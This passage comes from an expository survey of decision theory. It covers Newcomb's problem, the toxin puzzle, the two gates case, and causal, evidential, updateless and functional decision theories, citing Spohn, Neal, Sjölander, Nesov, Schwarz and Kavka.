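Spohn's model suits a predictor who reads intentions, because that predictor responds to the decision itself. Newcomb's problem is harder for the model, since the agent may not hear about the boxes until after the prediction. Spohn suggests that the agent was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. People may have commitments they have never thought about, just as they have many such beliefs, for example that no polar bears live in Africa. Spohn admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of the account.

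Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. Spohn's change of mind is an example. A predictor who examined him in the 1980s would have expected him to take both boxes, but by 2012 he would have taken one.

Spohn could answer that a better predictor would have foreseen the change. But that predictor would have to rely on something earlier than the final decision, such as the agent's character or education. In the philosopher Ellery Eells's graph of this case, an earlier cause influences both the prediction and the decision, but the decision does not influence the prediction. Spohn agrees that an agent in this position should take both boxes. The argument for one-boxing therefore works only if the agent has already decided when the predictor looks and will not revise that decision.

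Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to avoid this difficulty by treating a decision as a process instead of a single event. In their version the predictor interviews the agent, and they suggest that Spohn's common cause is the first stage of a process that runs from the interview to the final choice. The agent may change her mind several times, but her rationality connects the stages, because a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices mostly fit together over time.

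They compare the process to a golf swing. The ball leaves the club before the follow-through begins, but a golfer who plans to stop there will hit a bad shot, because people can't make the first half of a good swing without the second. An injured golfer might still argue for stopping: if the ball is already flying well, stopping does no harm, and if it isn't, following through won't help. This argument has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes, and a golfer who relied on it would play badly.

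The analogy is a better argument for planning to follow through than for actually following through. If the golfer could stop safely once the ball was in the air, stopping would protect her shoulder and leave the shot unchanged. Viger and colleagues think that an agent in Newcomb's problem can't separate the stages in this way. Suppose the agent convinces herself that she will take one box, then takes both because the predictor must have been convinced too. They expect the predictor to have noticed signs of this at the interview and left the opaque box empty. Two-boxers can accept that and still say that taking one box would have left her with nothing.

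The two sides disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Two-boxers think that someone who took one box and won $1,000,000 would have received $1,001,000 by taking both. Viger and colleagues think she would have received $1,000, because she would have had to be a different sort of person, and the predictor would have noticed. David Lewis held that we should keep the past fixed and imagine a tiny miracle just before the choice. Viger and colleagues object that the miracle would make her choice inconsistent with her own psychology and make a reliable predictor wrong. But a predictor who is 99% accurate is sometimes wrong, so one more mistake would fit the predictor's record.

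Under these theories, some people should still take both boxes. If a contestant falls ill after her interview and a friend plays instead, nobody has predicted what the friend will do, so the friend should take both. Anyone should take both if the predictor's past success was just luck.

In the two gates case, Spohn's approach gives a traveller who decides before the guard looks a stable preference for East. It also lets a causal decision theorist pay for a coin toss that the guard can't foresee, because deciding to toss the coin affects where the guard goes. Without a coin, though, a traveller who decides on East and obeys the ban on reconsidering gives up 62 on average.

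### Teaching everyone the same theory

Sjölander also includes the agent's way of deciding in the causal graph. The variable D stands for the decision theory the agent follows, and M stands for the agent's beliefs about how acts are connected to payoffs. In the simplest case, D and M determine the act. Because M is separate from the facts, a policy-maker can compare how well a theory performs across a population with how well its followers expect it to perform.

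Sjölander defines a follower of CDT as someone who chooses the act with the best average effect across the population. He proposes an alternative called personal decision theory, whose followers choose whatever they expect to be best for themselves. Suppose 70% of people would gain one unit of value by smoking and nothing by abstaining, while the reverse is true for the other 30%. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average gain is 0.7, compared with 1 if everyone follows personal decision theory and knows which group they are in.

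Sjölander proves that if agents' beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their payoffs only through their acts, personal decision theory does best and CDT does at least as well as EDT. The smoking gene case can meet both conditions. The result for personal decision theory isn't very surprising, because an agent with correct beliefs in this sense knows exactly what each act would bring them. Sjölander also suspects that some causal decision theorists already had the agent's own payoff in mind.

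Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition because the predictor may detect the agent's theory itself. This is how EDT can do better than the other two theories. Followers of CDT and personal decision theory both take two boxes, and they do equally well if the predictor treats them alike. A theory that prescribes randomising could do better than all three if the chance of a two-boxing prediction rises slowly at first as people become more likely to take both boxes.

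The same method applies to a predictor that reads intentions. In the toxin puzzle, suppose that the agents can't see their bank balance and that the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. A population that follows EDT, and therefore drinks, does better than one that follows CDT if its members' chance of being paid is more than one percentage point higher. A scanner that could read intentions at all well would probably produce a much larger difference.

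Sjölander's graph resembles Spohn's, since the agent's theory influences both the act and the prediction. But Sjölander's CDT agents take both boxes because they compare acts, while only the policy-maker compares ways of deciding. Adding the decision process to the graph therefore doesn't justify one-boxing unless the agent also compares decisions instead of acts, as Spohn's agent does.

### Predictors who rely on statistics

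Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works, and that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. Someone could run a version today using statistics. Suppose 80% of players belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor always forecasts one-boxing for the smaller group and forecasts it 14% of the time for the larger one. These forecasts are right for about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, which is accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

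Neal finds some support for this in an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. They falsely told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers in earlier games, and 65% of them took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. They had fitted the rule to the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for other people.

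Neal would take both boxes against a statistical predictor, and uses a simpler game to explain why. In this game, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, and fills every opaque box if most people would take one box. The players know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, but not which. A player who thinks she is typical should be 80% confident that her choice matches the majority's, so EDT recommends taking one box. But either everyone's opaque box contains $1 million or nobody's does, so players who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than players who take one.

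An evidential decision theorist could reply by considering many populations at once. If half of them have a one-boxing majority and half have a two-boxing majority, one-boxers win $800,000 on average and two-boxers win $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. Neal answers a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma by saying that nobody controls which group they belong to. Spohn's argument does not help the one-boxer either, because the forecast depends on facts about the group rather than on the player's own decision.

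### When the prediction is a simulation

Neal thinks statistics could never make a predictor almost perfect, because some people's choices depend on details such as which memories come to mind or whether their pencil breaks. To foresee these, the predictor would have to simulate a person's thoughts in detail. Neal assumes that the simulation would be conscious and have the same kinds of thoughts as the person. Someone deciding how many boxes to take could not tell whether they were the person or the simulation.

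If the agent is the simulation, their choice comes before the prediction and causes it. Suppose the agent thinks both possibilities are equally likely, and wants the real person to get the money in either case. The causal advantage of taking one box is then

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

so CDT and EDT both recommend it. The probability of being the simulation need not be as high as one half, since anything above about one in a thousand is enough.

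This argument doesn't require the agent to have decided in advance, but it depends on Neal's assumptions about the simulation. If the simulation cared only about itself, the agent would choose as if they were the real person, and a causal decision theorist would take both boxes. Neal would also take both if the simulation were not conscious, because agents would then know that they were real. For the same reason, Neal's argument doesn't support drinking the toxin if the scanner detects intentions without simulating anyone.

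Neal also considers a predictor who runs three simulations, each with its own random events, and predicts the choice that most of them make. An agent who takes both boxes about one time in 6,000 can expect eight cents more than the $1 million they would get by always taking one. The gain is tiny, but it shows that the person and the simulations need not all make the same choice.

### Betting on the predictor

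In Newcomb insurance, a problem devised by Arif Ahmed, the agent must also bet on whether the predictor was right. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. The agent places the bet after choosing one box or two, but before seeing what is inside. Betting that the forecast was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

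| Plan | Forecast was one box | Forecast was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the forecast was, taking two boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $50 more than taking one box and betting that it was right. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong also pays $50 more than taking two and betting that it was right. A causal decision theorist who chooses a whole plan will therefore plan to bet that the predictor was wrong. But if the predictor is 80% accurate, then once the agent has chosen the boxes, betting that it was right is worth $5 and betting that it was wrong is worth −$5. The causal decision theorist then bets that the predictor was right, and so follows a plan that was certain to pay less than another. Ahmed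 concludes that two-boxers can't criticise one-boxers merely for missing an option that would certainly have paid more.

Neal points out that the causal decision theorist will also struggle to choose a plan. Taking one box and betting wrong is worth $75 for certain. If p is the probability that the forecast was one box, taking two boxes and betting wrong is worth 200p − 25 dollars. An agent who leans strongly towards two boxes will put p close to 0.2, which makes the two-box plan worth only about $15. If they then lean towards one box, p rises towards 0.8, and the two-box plan is worth about $135.

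Neal imagines that the agent has a button that switches the choice between one box and two, and a timer that stops at an unknown moment and makes the current choice final. An agent who follows the calculation will keep pressing the button and spend about half the time on each choice. The final choice is effectively random, and Neal argues that only a detailed simulation could predict it well enough. If so, Newcomb insurance is impossible with a predictor who relies on statistics.

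However, this applies only to agents who expect to stick to a plan of betting wrong. Agents who foresee that they will bet right can make a stable choice. If they start out thinking the forecast was one box, they prefer to take one box, which makes them more confident that this was the forecast. The same is true for two boxes. Neal doubts that careful people would let a first impression decide their choice, but a statistical predictor might still do well with people who did.

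For the same reason, a guard in the two gates case probably could not foresee a wavering traveller's final choice 90% of the time. The guard might read the traveller's intention accurately at one moment, but the traveller could change it many times before reaching a gate.

Newcomb insurance is easier to resolve if the predictor simulates the agent. If the agent and the simulation both take one box and bet that the prediction is right, the agent receives $125. Neither has a reason to switch, and no other plan has a higher expected value in Ahmed's version. Neal concludes that CDT and EDT both recommend this plan.

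Simulation doesn't make the two gates case stable in the same way. Suppose the guard goes to whichever gate the simulated traveller chooses. The traveller thinks they are equally likely to be real or simulated, and that the other version will choose East with probability e. The causal values are

C(East) = ½ × 100(1 − e) + ½ × 80(1 − e) = 90(1 − e)

C(West) = ½ × 80e + ½ × 100e = 90e

East is better only if the other version will probably choose West, and West is better only if the other version will probably choose East. A traveller who expects both versions to think alike therefore has a reason to abandon whichever gate they are inclined to choose. If each version tosses its own fair coin, they choose different gates half the time, and the real traveller can expect 45.

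## Choosing a policy before the predictor looks

If a traveller compares the two gates after the guard has moved, they have a reason to abandon whichever gate they favour. An updateless traveller instead asks which rule for leaving town would have been best to adopt before the guard looked, and follows it. Spohn also puts the choice before the prediction, but his agent must have decided by then. An updateless agent can do all its thinking afterwards, as long as it chooses as if the predictor had not yet looked.

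### Dai's theory and functional decision theory

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a computer program, S, that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. Given the same input, every copy of S returns the same output, as does any other program that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the universe as a large program in which S may run in several places, including inside a predictor. S works out how the universe would run for each output it might return, and picks the output that leads to the best results.

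The agent never revises its probabilities after an observation, but it can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The rule with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls left in the urn. After one red ball, the agent therefore states 4/9, as an ordinary learner would. An updateless agent behaves differently from an ordinary learner when its action after one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else.

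Yudkowsky and Soares reach similar verdicts by changing CDT. They start with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both add 6,288 and 1,048, both display 7,336, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

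A follower of CDT imagines changing an act and its effects while everything else stays the same. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) imagines changing the output of their own decision function, along with everything that depends on that output, such as an accurate forecast of it. If δ is the agent's decision function and x is what the agent observes, the value of doing a is

F(a) = E[U | do(δ(x) = a)]

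Here E is an average over possible outcomes, U is the value of the outcome, and "do" means setting the function's output directly in a graph that shows what depends on what. The observation x determines which output the agent sets, but the agent does not discard the possibilities that x rules out.

Followers of FDT take one box in Newcomb's problem but still smoke if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, because the predictor's forecast depends on how they reason and the gene does not. The two problems differ even by causal standards. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a follower of CDT would gladly be bound in advance to take one box but would refuse to be bound not to smoke, even before any cancer had spread.

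Dai's theory and FDT differ mainly in how the agent works out what depends on its output. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplies probabilities for how the world would run given each output. Yudkowsky and Soares require a graph, and their agent ignores any correlation that the graph does not explain. Their agent also chooses a single output for the current observation, whereas the agent in Dai's revised theory chooses a whole policy. That can matter when copies of an agent have to coordinate. For example, one copy might see the number 1 and the other the number 2, and they win a prize only if one presses a red button and the other a blue one. An agent that chooses each output separately must guess what its copy will do, while one that chooses a policy can pick "red for 1, blue for 2". Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version of FDT that chooses policies, so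 this difference is mostly one of presentation.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that neither theory has a full formal definition, which makes them hard to compare. They treat whether a theory is updateless separately from what kind of dependence matters, and so obtain updateless versions of EDT and CDT as well. The table gives their verdicts for Newcomb's problem, its transparent-box version, and a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical code.

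| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

When both boxes are transparent, updateless causal decision theory already leaves the $1,000 behind, because the agent's policy physically influences the prediction. Functional decision theory's subjunctive dependence changes the choice only against an identical opponent, whose policy the agent cannot physically influence.

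### Drinking with the money in the bank

In the toxin puzzle, suppose again that the illness is as bad as losing $10,000 and that the scanner is perfect. An agent whose policy is to drink when it sees the million in its account intends at midnight to drink, so it receives the money and then becomes ill, for a net gain of $990,000. If its policy is not to drink, the scanner finds no intention to drink and the agent gets nothing. An updateless agent therefore chooses the first policy and drinks.

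This seems odd because by the afternoon the million is in the bank and nobody will take it back. Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about transparent boxes also applies here. The agent asks what its decision function should return when the balance shows a million. If the function returned "don't drink", the scanner would have found no intention to drink the night before, and the balance would not show a million. So the agent compares being rich and ill with never having received the money, rather than with being rich and well.

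The agent can also form the intention to drink. Kavka argued that people can't intend to do what they believe they will have no good reason to do. An updateless agent believes it has a good reason to drink, because drinking is part of the best policy, and it expects to act on that reason tomorrow. It can therefore win the million even if, as Bratman would say, it is wrong about what counts as a reason.

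Gauthier's agent drinks the toxin too, but an updateless agent also pays in counterfactual mugging after the coin lands heads, for the sake of what it would have won on tails. Gauthier required that keeping a commitment leave the agent better off than never having made it. If we apply this test when the time comes to act, drinking the toxin passes, because the drinker is $990,000 better off than if they had never intended to drink. Paying after heads fails, because it leaves the agent $100 worse off.

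### The two gates case, solved by policy

A perfect guard blocks every plan that settles on a gate, even a plan to concentrate on the West gate until the guard has moved and then leave by East. The guard reads the whole plan and goes to East. Without some way to randomise, an updateless traveller facing a 90% accurate guard goes East and expects 10, like a follower of EDT.

The traveller can do much better if the guard can read only the odds. Suppose the traveller's policy is to leave by East with probability p, and the guard can do no better than copy those odds, standing at East with probability p independently of what the traveller's coin shows. The traveller then expects

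p × 100(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 80p = 180p(1 − p)

This is zero if p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 45 when p is ½. Equal odds are best even though East is the better gate. For any p, the traveller is as likely to leave by East while the guard is at West as to leave by West while the guard is at East, so the difference in prizes is no reason to choose one gate more often.

Randomising doesn't help against every predictor that reads odds. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a learning program on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. If the program takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability

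p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The program's expected winnings then rise or fall in a straight line as p increases, so it should always take one box if α is above 0.55 and always take both if α is below it. At exactly 0.55, every value of p gives the same expected winnings.

If the guard follows the same formula with an accuracy of 0.9, the traveller expects 8 + 146p − 144p², which again peaks at about 45, when p is about 0.51. The traveller gains from randomising because the value of each gate depends on where the guard is. In Newcomb's problem, taking the second box always adds $1, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. Aryal and colleagues report that their method also finds the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, and that some of these problems require randomising.

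The traveller also has to obey the coin. Suppose a fair coin comes up West. The guard is equally likely to be at either gate, so going West is worth 40 and going East is worth 50. A follower of CDT would ignore the coin and go East. But someone who obeys the coin only when it comes up East always goes East, and a guard who could read that policy would be waiting there. The updateless traveller goes West, giving up 10 in expected value at that moment to keep a policy that was worth 45.

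### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a follower of FDT stays in Damascus when the journey to Aleppo has a cost and Death is never wrong. When they imagine leaving, they also imagine that Death's book lists Aleppo, so leaving would only waste the cost of the journey. Expecting to stay gives them no reason to leave, so the instability disappears. They would pay $1 for a coin toss that Death can't foresee.

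A follower of EDT makes the same choices, but EDT and FDT disagree about the blackmailer who writes to homeowners about termites. Followers of EDT pay. Followers of FDT refuse, because in the scenario they imagine, refusing affects whether the letter would have arrived but not how likely the house is to have termites. Soares and Levinstein offer FDT as a theory that avoids the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT.

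### Boxes the agent can see into

If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the agent can see the forecast and defy it. Suppose the predictor fills the large box whenever it forecasts that the agent will take one box. The agent then has four possible policies, which match Scriven's four ways of responding to a forecast.

| Policy | Sees a full box | Sees an empty box | True forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
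| Always take one | Takes one | Takes one | One box |
| Always take both | Takes both | Takes both | Both boxes |
| Take one only if the million is there | Takes one | Takes both | Either |
| Take one only if the million is absent | Takes both | Takes one | Neither |

An agent who takes one box only when the million is absent makes every forecast false, so, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, a problem that describes the predictor as 99% accurate is inconsistent for that agent. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids this by forbidding agents to adopt such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead use the version in which the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was full.

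They propose as a general principle that an accurate forecast should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on the act. In their graphs, each act has a separate point for the rule that produces it. If the forecast depended on the act, and the agent saw the forecast before acting, the arrows would form a circle from the act to the forecast and back. If the forecast depends on the rule instead, arrows run from the rule to both the forecast and the act, and from the forecast to the act, without forming a circle.

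Each policy now has exactly one true forecast. If an agent would take only the large box on seeing it empty, but both boxes on seeing the million in it, a perfect predictor leaves the large box empty. The agent then takes only that box and gets nothing. The forecast was still correct, because it was about what the agent would do on seeing the box full. The principle makes the problem consistent by requiring less of the predictor, which still can't announce a true forecast to someone who will do the opposite.

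Suppose an agent in the toxin puzzle plans to drink only if it finds the million in its account. If the scanner reports an intention to drink, the agent is paid and drinks. If the scanner reports no intention, the agent isn't paid and doesn't drink. Either report would match what the agent does. If the billionaire's contract pays for a plan to drink on receiving the money, this agent gets the million. If the contract requires an unconditional intention, the agent needs a policy of drinking whether or not the money arrives. With a perfect scanner, an agent with that policy never drinks unpaid, because the money always arrives.

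### An agent that must not predict itself

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) considers agents that choose by proving theorems about themselves. Such an agent is a program that knows its own code. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I do this, I get that much" and takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's own program. The agent can prove that if it takes one box it gets $1,000,000, and that if it takes both it gets $1,000. An agent that finds these proofs takes one box. But in formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes both boxes, "If I take one box, I get nothing" is true. An agent that found a proof of this statement first would take both boxes, and its choice would make the statement true. Nesov calls such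 a statement "spurious" when it is true only because the agent does not do what its first part describes.

Nesov adds a diagonal step to the program to guarantee that the agent can't learn its own choice too early. Before choosing, the agent searches all proofs up to a certain length for a proof that it will not do a particular act. If it finds one, it does that act. A sound system of logic proves only true statements, so the agent will never find such a proof.

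It rules out early spurious proofs as follows:

1. The genuine proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 has some length L.
2. Suppose there were also a proof, no longer than L, that one-boxing yields nothing.
3. One-boxing cannot yield both amounts, so the two proofs together would show that the agent does not take one box. The combined proof would be slightly longer than 2L.
4. If the diagonal step covers proofs of that length, the agent would find this proof and take one box.
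5. The system would then have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. So the spurious proof does not exist.

The programmer has to know L in advance. A commenter on Nesov's post objected that making the search longer changes the program, which might make the genuine proof longer too. Nesov replied that the method needs only an upper limit on L that still holds after the change.

In effect, the diagonal step makes the program satisfy Levi's rule that deliberation excludes prediction. The program can prove what would follow from each choice without being able to prove what it will do. Nesov suggests that this combination may be what it means to control an event.

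A harder problem arises when the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can then learn the forecast by simulating the predictor. Once it knows the forecast, it takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more. The predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. Faster reasoning therefore costs the agent almost a million dollars here, although it helped the agent to escape prediction in Scriven's contest.

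Nesov suggests having the predictor forecast one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent takes one box. The agent spends a small number of steps looking for a proof that the forecast is one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. It can't find such a proof, because the predictor would then have proved something false. But the agent may be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have forecast this, and such a proof would give it a reason to take one box.

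In the comments, Dai objected that simulating the predictor would give the agent the proof it is supposed not to find. Nesov answered that the agent chooses before it has run enough steps to simulate the predictor. Dai also asked how the agent could tell which parts of the world to treat in this way. Nesov did not settle that question, and he listed proving that both sides one-box as an open problem.

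An updateless agent may still need this device. It ignores the sight of a full box, but here the forecast is the result of a calculation, and it is unclear how an agent that reasons by proof could ignore something it has proved.

### Sticking to the policy when it no longer pays

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects to functional decision theory (FDT) with a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. A follower of FDT refuses to pay, because blackmailers seldom bother people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this "insane", since you can no longer choose to avoid being blackmailed.

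Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case in which the price is $1,000 and the damage would be $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer always targets people who would pay, and mistakenly targets 0.09% of those who would not. A policy of paying then costs $1,000, while refusing costs $900 on average. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, they would pay. At Schwarz's price of $1, with the same damage, they would refuse only if the blackmailer mistakenly targeted fewer than one in a million of the people who would not pay.

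More accurate predictors allow more extreme examples. In one by the philosopher William MacAskill, an agent must take one of two open boxes, and taking the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. The agent can see the bomb. Suppose that dying is as bad as losing $10 million and that the predictor is wrong once in a billion predictions. A policy of taking the left-hand box even when it contains a bomb then costs one cent on average, while a policy of taking the right-hand box costs $100. An agent who follows FDT therefore takes the left-hand box even after seeing the bomb, and dies to avoid paying $100.

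Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for accepting such verdicts. If followers of CDT and EDT knew they would face the transparent boxes, they would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind yourself, it is also rational to act as if you had. They add that a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the large box is full, but a follower of FDT does not need one.

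Before the predictor looks, these are good reasons to want to be someone who follows FDT. Critics can accept that and still deny that leaving the money is rational, just as Levy holds that intending to drink the toxin is rational but drinking it is not. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its view about blackmail from premises the other accepts.

Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse, and among people looking at a full box, those who take both boxes leave with more. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count how often people end up in each situation. Schwarz agrees that someone designing an agent should count this, but points out that the best design would depend on the agent's surroundings. If somebody punished followers of FDT, a designer would do well to build a different kind of agent.

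Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. In a fair problem, they say, what agents get depends only on how they behave in that problem, not on the theory that led to that behaviour. They admit this is hard to make precise. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, a follower of FDT, and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses and others may win. The guard in the two gates case resembles the person with the copy, but the guard reads whichever traveller is present, so the case doesn't single out any theory.

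Schwarz gives another example in which followers of FDT have worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably not have had him, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. This objection doesn't apply to updateless CDT, because the man's policy has no physical effect on what his father did. The objection counts against subjunctive dependence more than against choosing policies in advance.

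Schwarz suggests that pride is a simpler way to discourage blackmailers. Someone who would rather be ruined than give in has causal grounds for refusing to pay, so blackmailers will leave them alone. Such pride may explain why people sometimes act against their narrower interests. But pride doesn't help with the toxin puzzle, in which the agent has no further motive for drinking.

Defenders of updateless theories can also ask whether the agent could be in the situation described. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take both boxes never sees a full one, so asking what that agent should do with a full box means asking about an event that its own policy makes impossible. On this view, choosing is partly a way of making bad situations impossible, and we should judge a policy by how its followers do in the whole problem. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint about the smoker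 case. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with cancer, so a follower of EDT who believes in the correlation would have false beliefs about people like themselves.

This defence works best with perfect predictors. Schwarz's blackmailer makes mistakes, so some people who would refuse still receive a demand. Defenders then have to say that these people should accept ruin because their policy does well on average, and Schwarz denies this.

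### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

FDT also faces a technical problem, which is that the output of an agent's decision function is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159. Yudkowsky and Soares have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians often reason about unproven claims that may turn out to be impossible.

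Schwarz points out that when mathematicians assume something false to refute it, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If followers of FDT did the same, they could conclude both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would be full. Nesov's spurious proofs are a form of the same problem. Schwarz also asks whether, when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, we should hold its answers to other problems fixed. If we don't, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in an unrelated problem.

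FDT is harder to apply when the predictor doesn't run a copy of the agent's decision function, and most predictors don't. A good judge of character may predict people's choices without following their reasoning. FDT's recommendation then depends on whether her forecast would have been different if the agent's function had given a different output. If we judge this by how often her forecasts match people's choices, FDT becomes much like updateless EDT, and a smoker would again have to treat smoking as a sign of cancer. To avoid this, defenders of FDT need a way to tell which matches reflect subjunctive dependence. Without one, it is unclear what FDT recommends even in Newcomb's original problem.

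In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek favours CDT but thinks impossible suppositions are less of a problem for FDT than critics claim. Most people don't know exactly which function describes the way they decide. When they ask what would happen if their way of deciding led them to take one box, they can imagine having a different way of deciding, which is possible. This gives the verdicts supporters of FDT want in Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and the smoking case.

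The impossible supposition arises only for agents who are certain which function they follow, and who would remain certain whatever it recommended. Kocurek thinks that few people are like this, but that an artificial agent with access to its own code might be. For such agents, Kocurek suggests understanding the supposition as a change in what its terms mean. The agent considers interpretations of the terms that would make the supposition true, and asks what else would then be true. It still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable.

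*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to make the suppositions precise by extending cause and effect to logical facts. Unlike in an ordinary causal graph, an agent in a logical graph can already have observed the effects of an act it has yet to choose. Parfit's hitchhiker knows that he is in town, but his rescue depends on whether his decision function tells him to pay. The paper proposes that when he imagines a different output, he should set aside everything he has learned about facts that depend on that output, including his rescue. He then compares paying with being left in the desert, and pays.

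The proposal also needs a way to draw the graph. The agent guesses intuitively which facts depend on which, then checks the guess against its probabilities. In a correct graph, some facts should give no further information about one another once others are known. If the agent is already certain of the facts, it has no useful probabilities to check, so it would have to go back to an earlier state of knowledge or measure how much the shortest arguments for two facts have in common. By the proposal's own account, a proper definition would not need the initial guess. The guess is easy in the two gates case because we are told that the guard reads the traveller's plan. When we are told only that a predictor has a good record, the agent's guess determines its answer.

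### The cost of ignoring what you know

An updateless agent also needs starting probabilities, or a "prior". *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants the best expected results according to its prior. But it argues that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complicated environments, partly because a bad prior can trap them.

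Suppose an agent's prior gives a 1% chance to a world with a red door and a wealthy being who can read policies. The being pays $1,000,000 to agents who would burn $100 if they saw a blue door. In the other 99%, the door is blue and the being does not exist. The agent sees a blue door. Under its prior, the policy of burning the money has an expected gain of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and an expected cost of 0.99 × $100 = $99, so the agent burns the money even though it now knows that the being does not exist. If 1% was far too high, no observation will correct the error, because the agent is already ignoring conclusive evidence. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, but paying seems more reasonable there because the odds of a fair coin are not in doubt.

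It is also unclear how much mathematics the prior should include. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging asks for $100 if the millionth digit of π is even, and otherwise rewards agents who would have paid. An agent whose prior includes the digit has nothing to gain by paying when it is even, but one whose prior treats the digit as a coin toss pays even after calculating it. The agent described in *Operationalizing FDT* does not pay unless a separate rule makes it disregard some of the mathematics it knows.

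*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* also warns that updateless agents may fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents must divide a sum of money, and each commits to a policy before learning anything about the other. If both commit to accepting no less than 60%, they can't agree, and neither will change its policy after learning the other's.

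## Players who anticipate one another's intentions

When two agents divide a sum of money, each has to predict someone who is also predicting them. Newcomb's predictor acts on a forecast of the agent, but the agent doesn't need to consider the predictor's preferences. In a game, every player has preferences, and each player's best move depends on what they expect the others to do. An intention can then be valuable mainly because of how other players respond to it.

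### Intending to retaliate

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail because leaks or spies would expose it. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose an attack on a nation would kill 50 million people, and retaliating would kill another 50 million. The chance of an attack is 20% if the nation doesn't intend to retaliate and 1% if it does. The expected number of deaths is then 10 million (0.2 × 50 million) without the intention and 1 million (0.01 × 100 million) with it. So it seems right to form the intention, even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

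This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what you know to be wrong. Kavka replies that the principle does not account for the autonomous effects of an intention, which here include preventing the attack. The philosopher Anthony Kenny keeps the principle and concludes that forming the intention is wrong. Gauthier concludes that retaliating would be right, as he does about drinking the toxin. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sides with Kavka, arguing that forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so we can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second.

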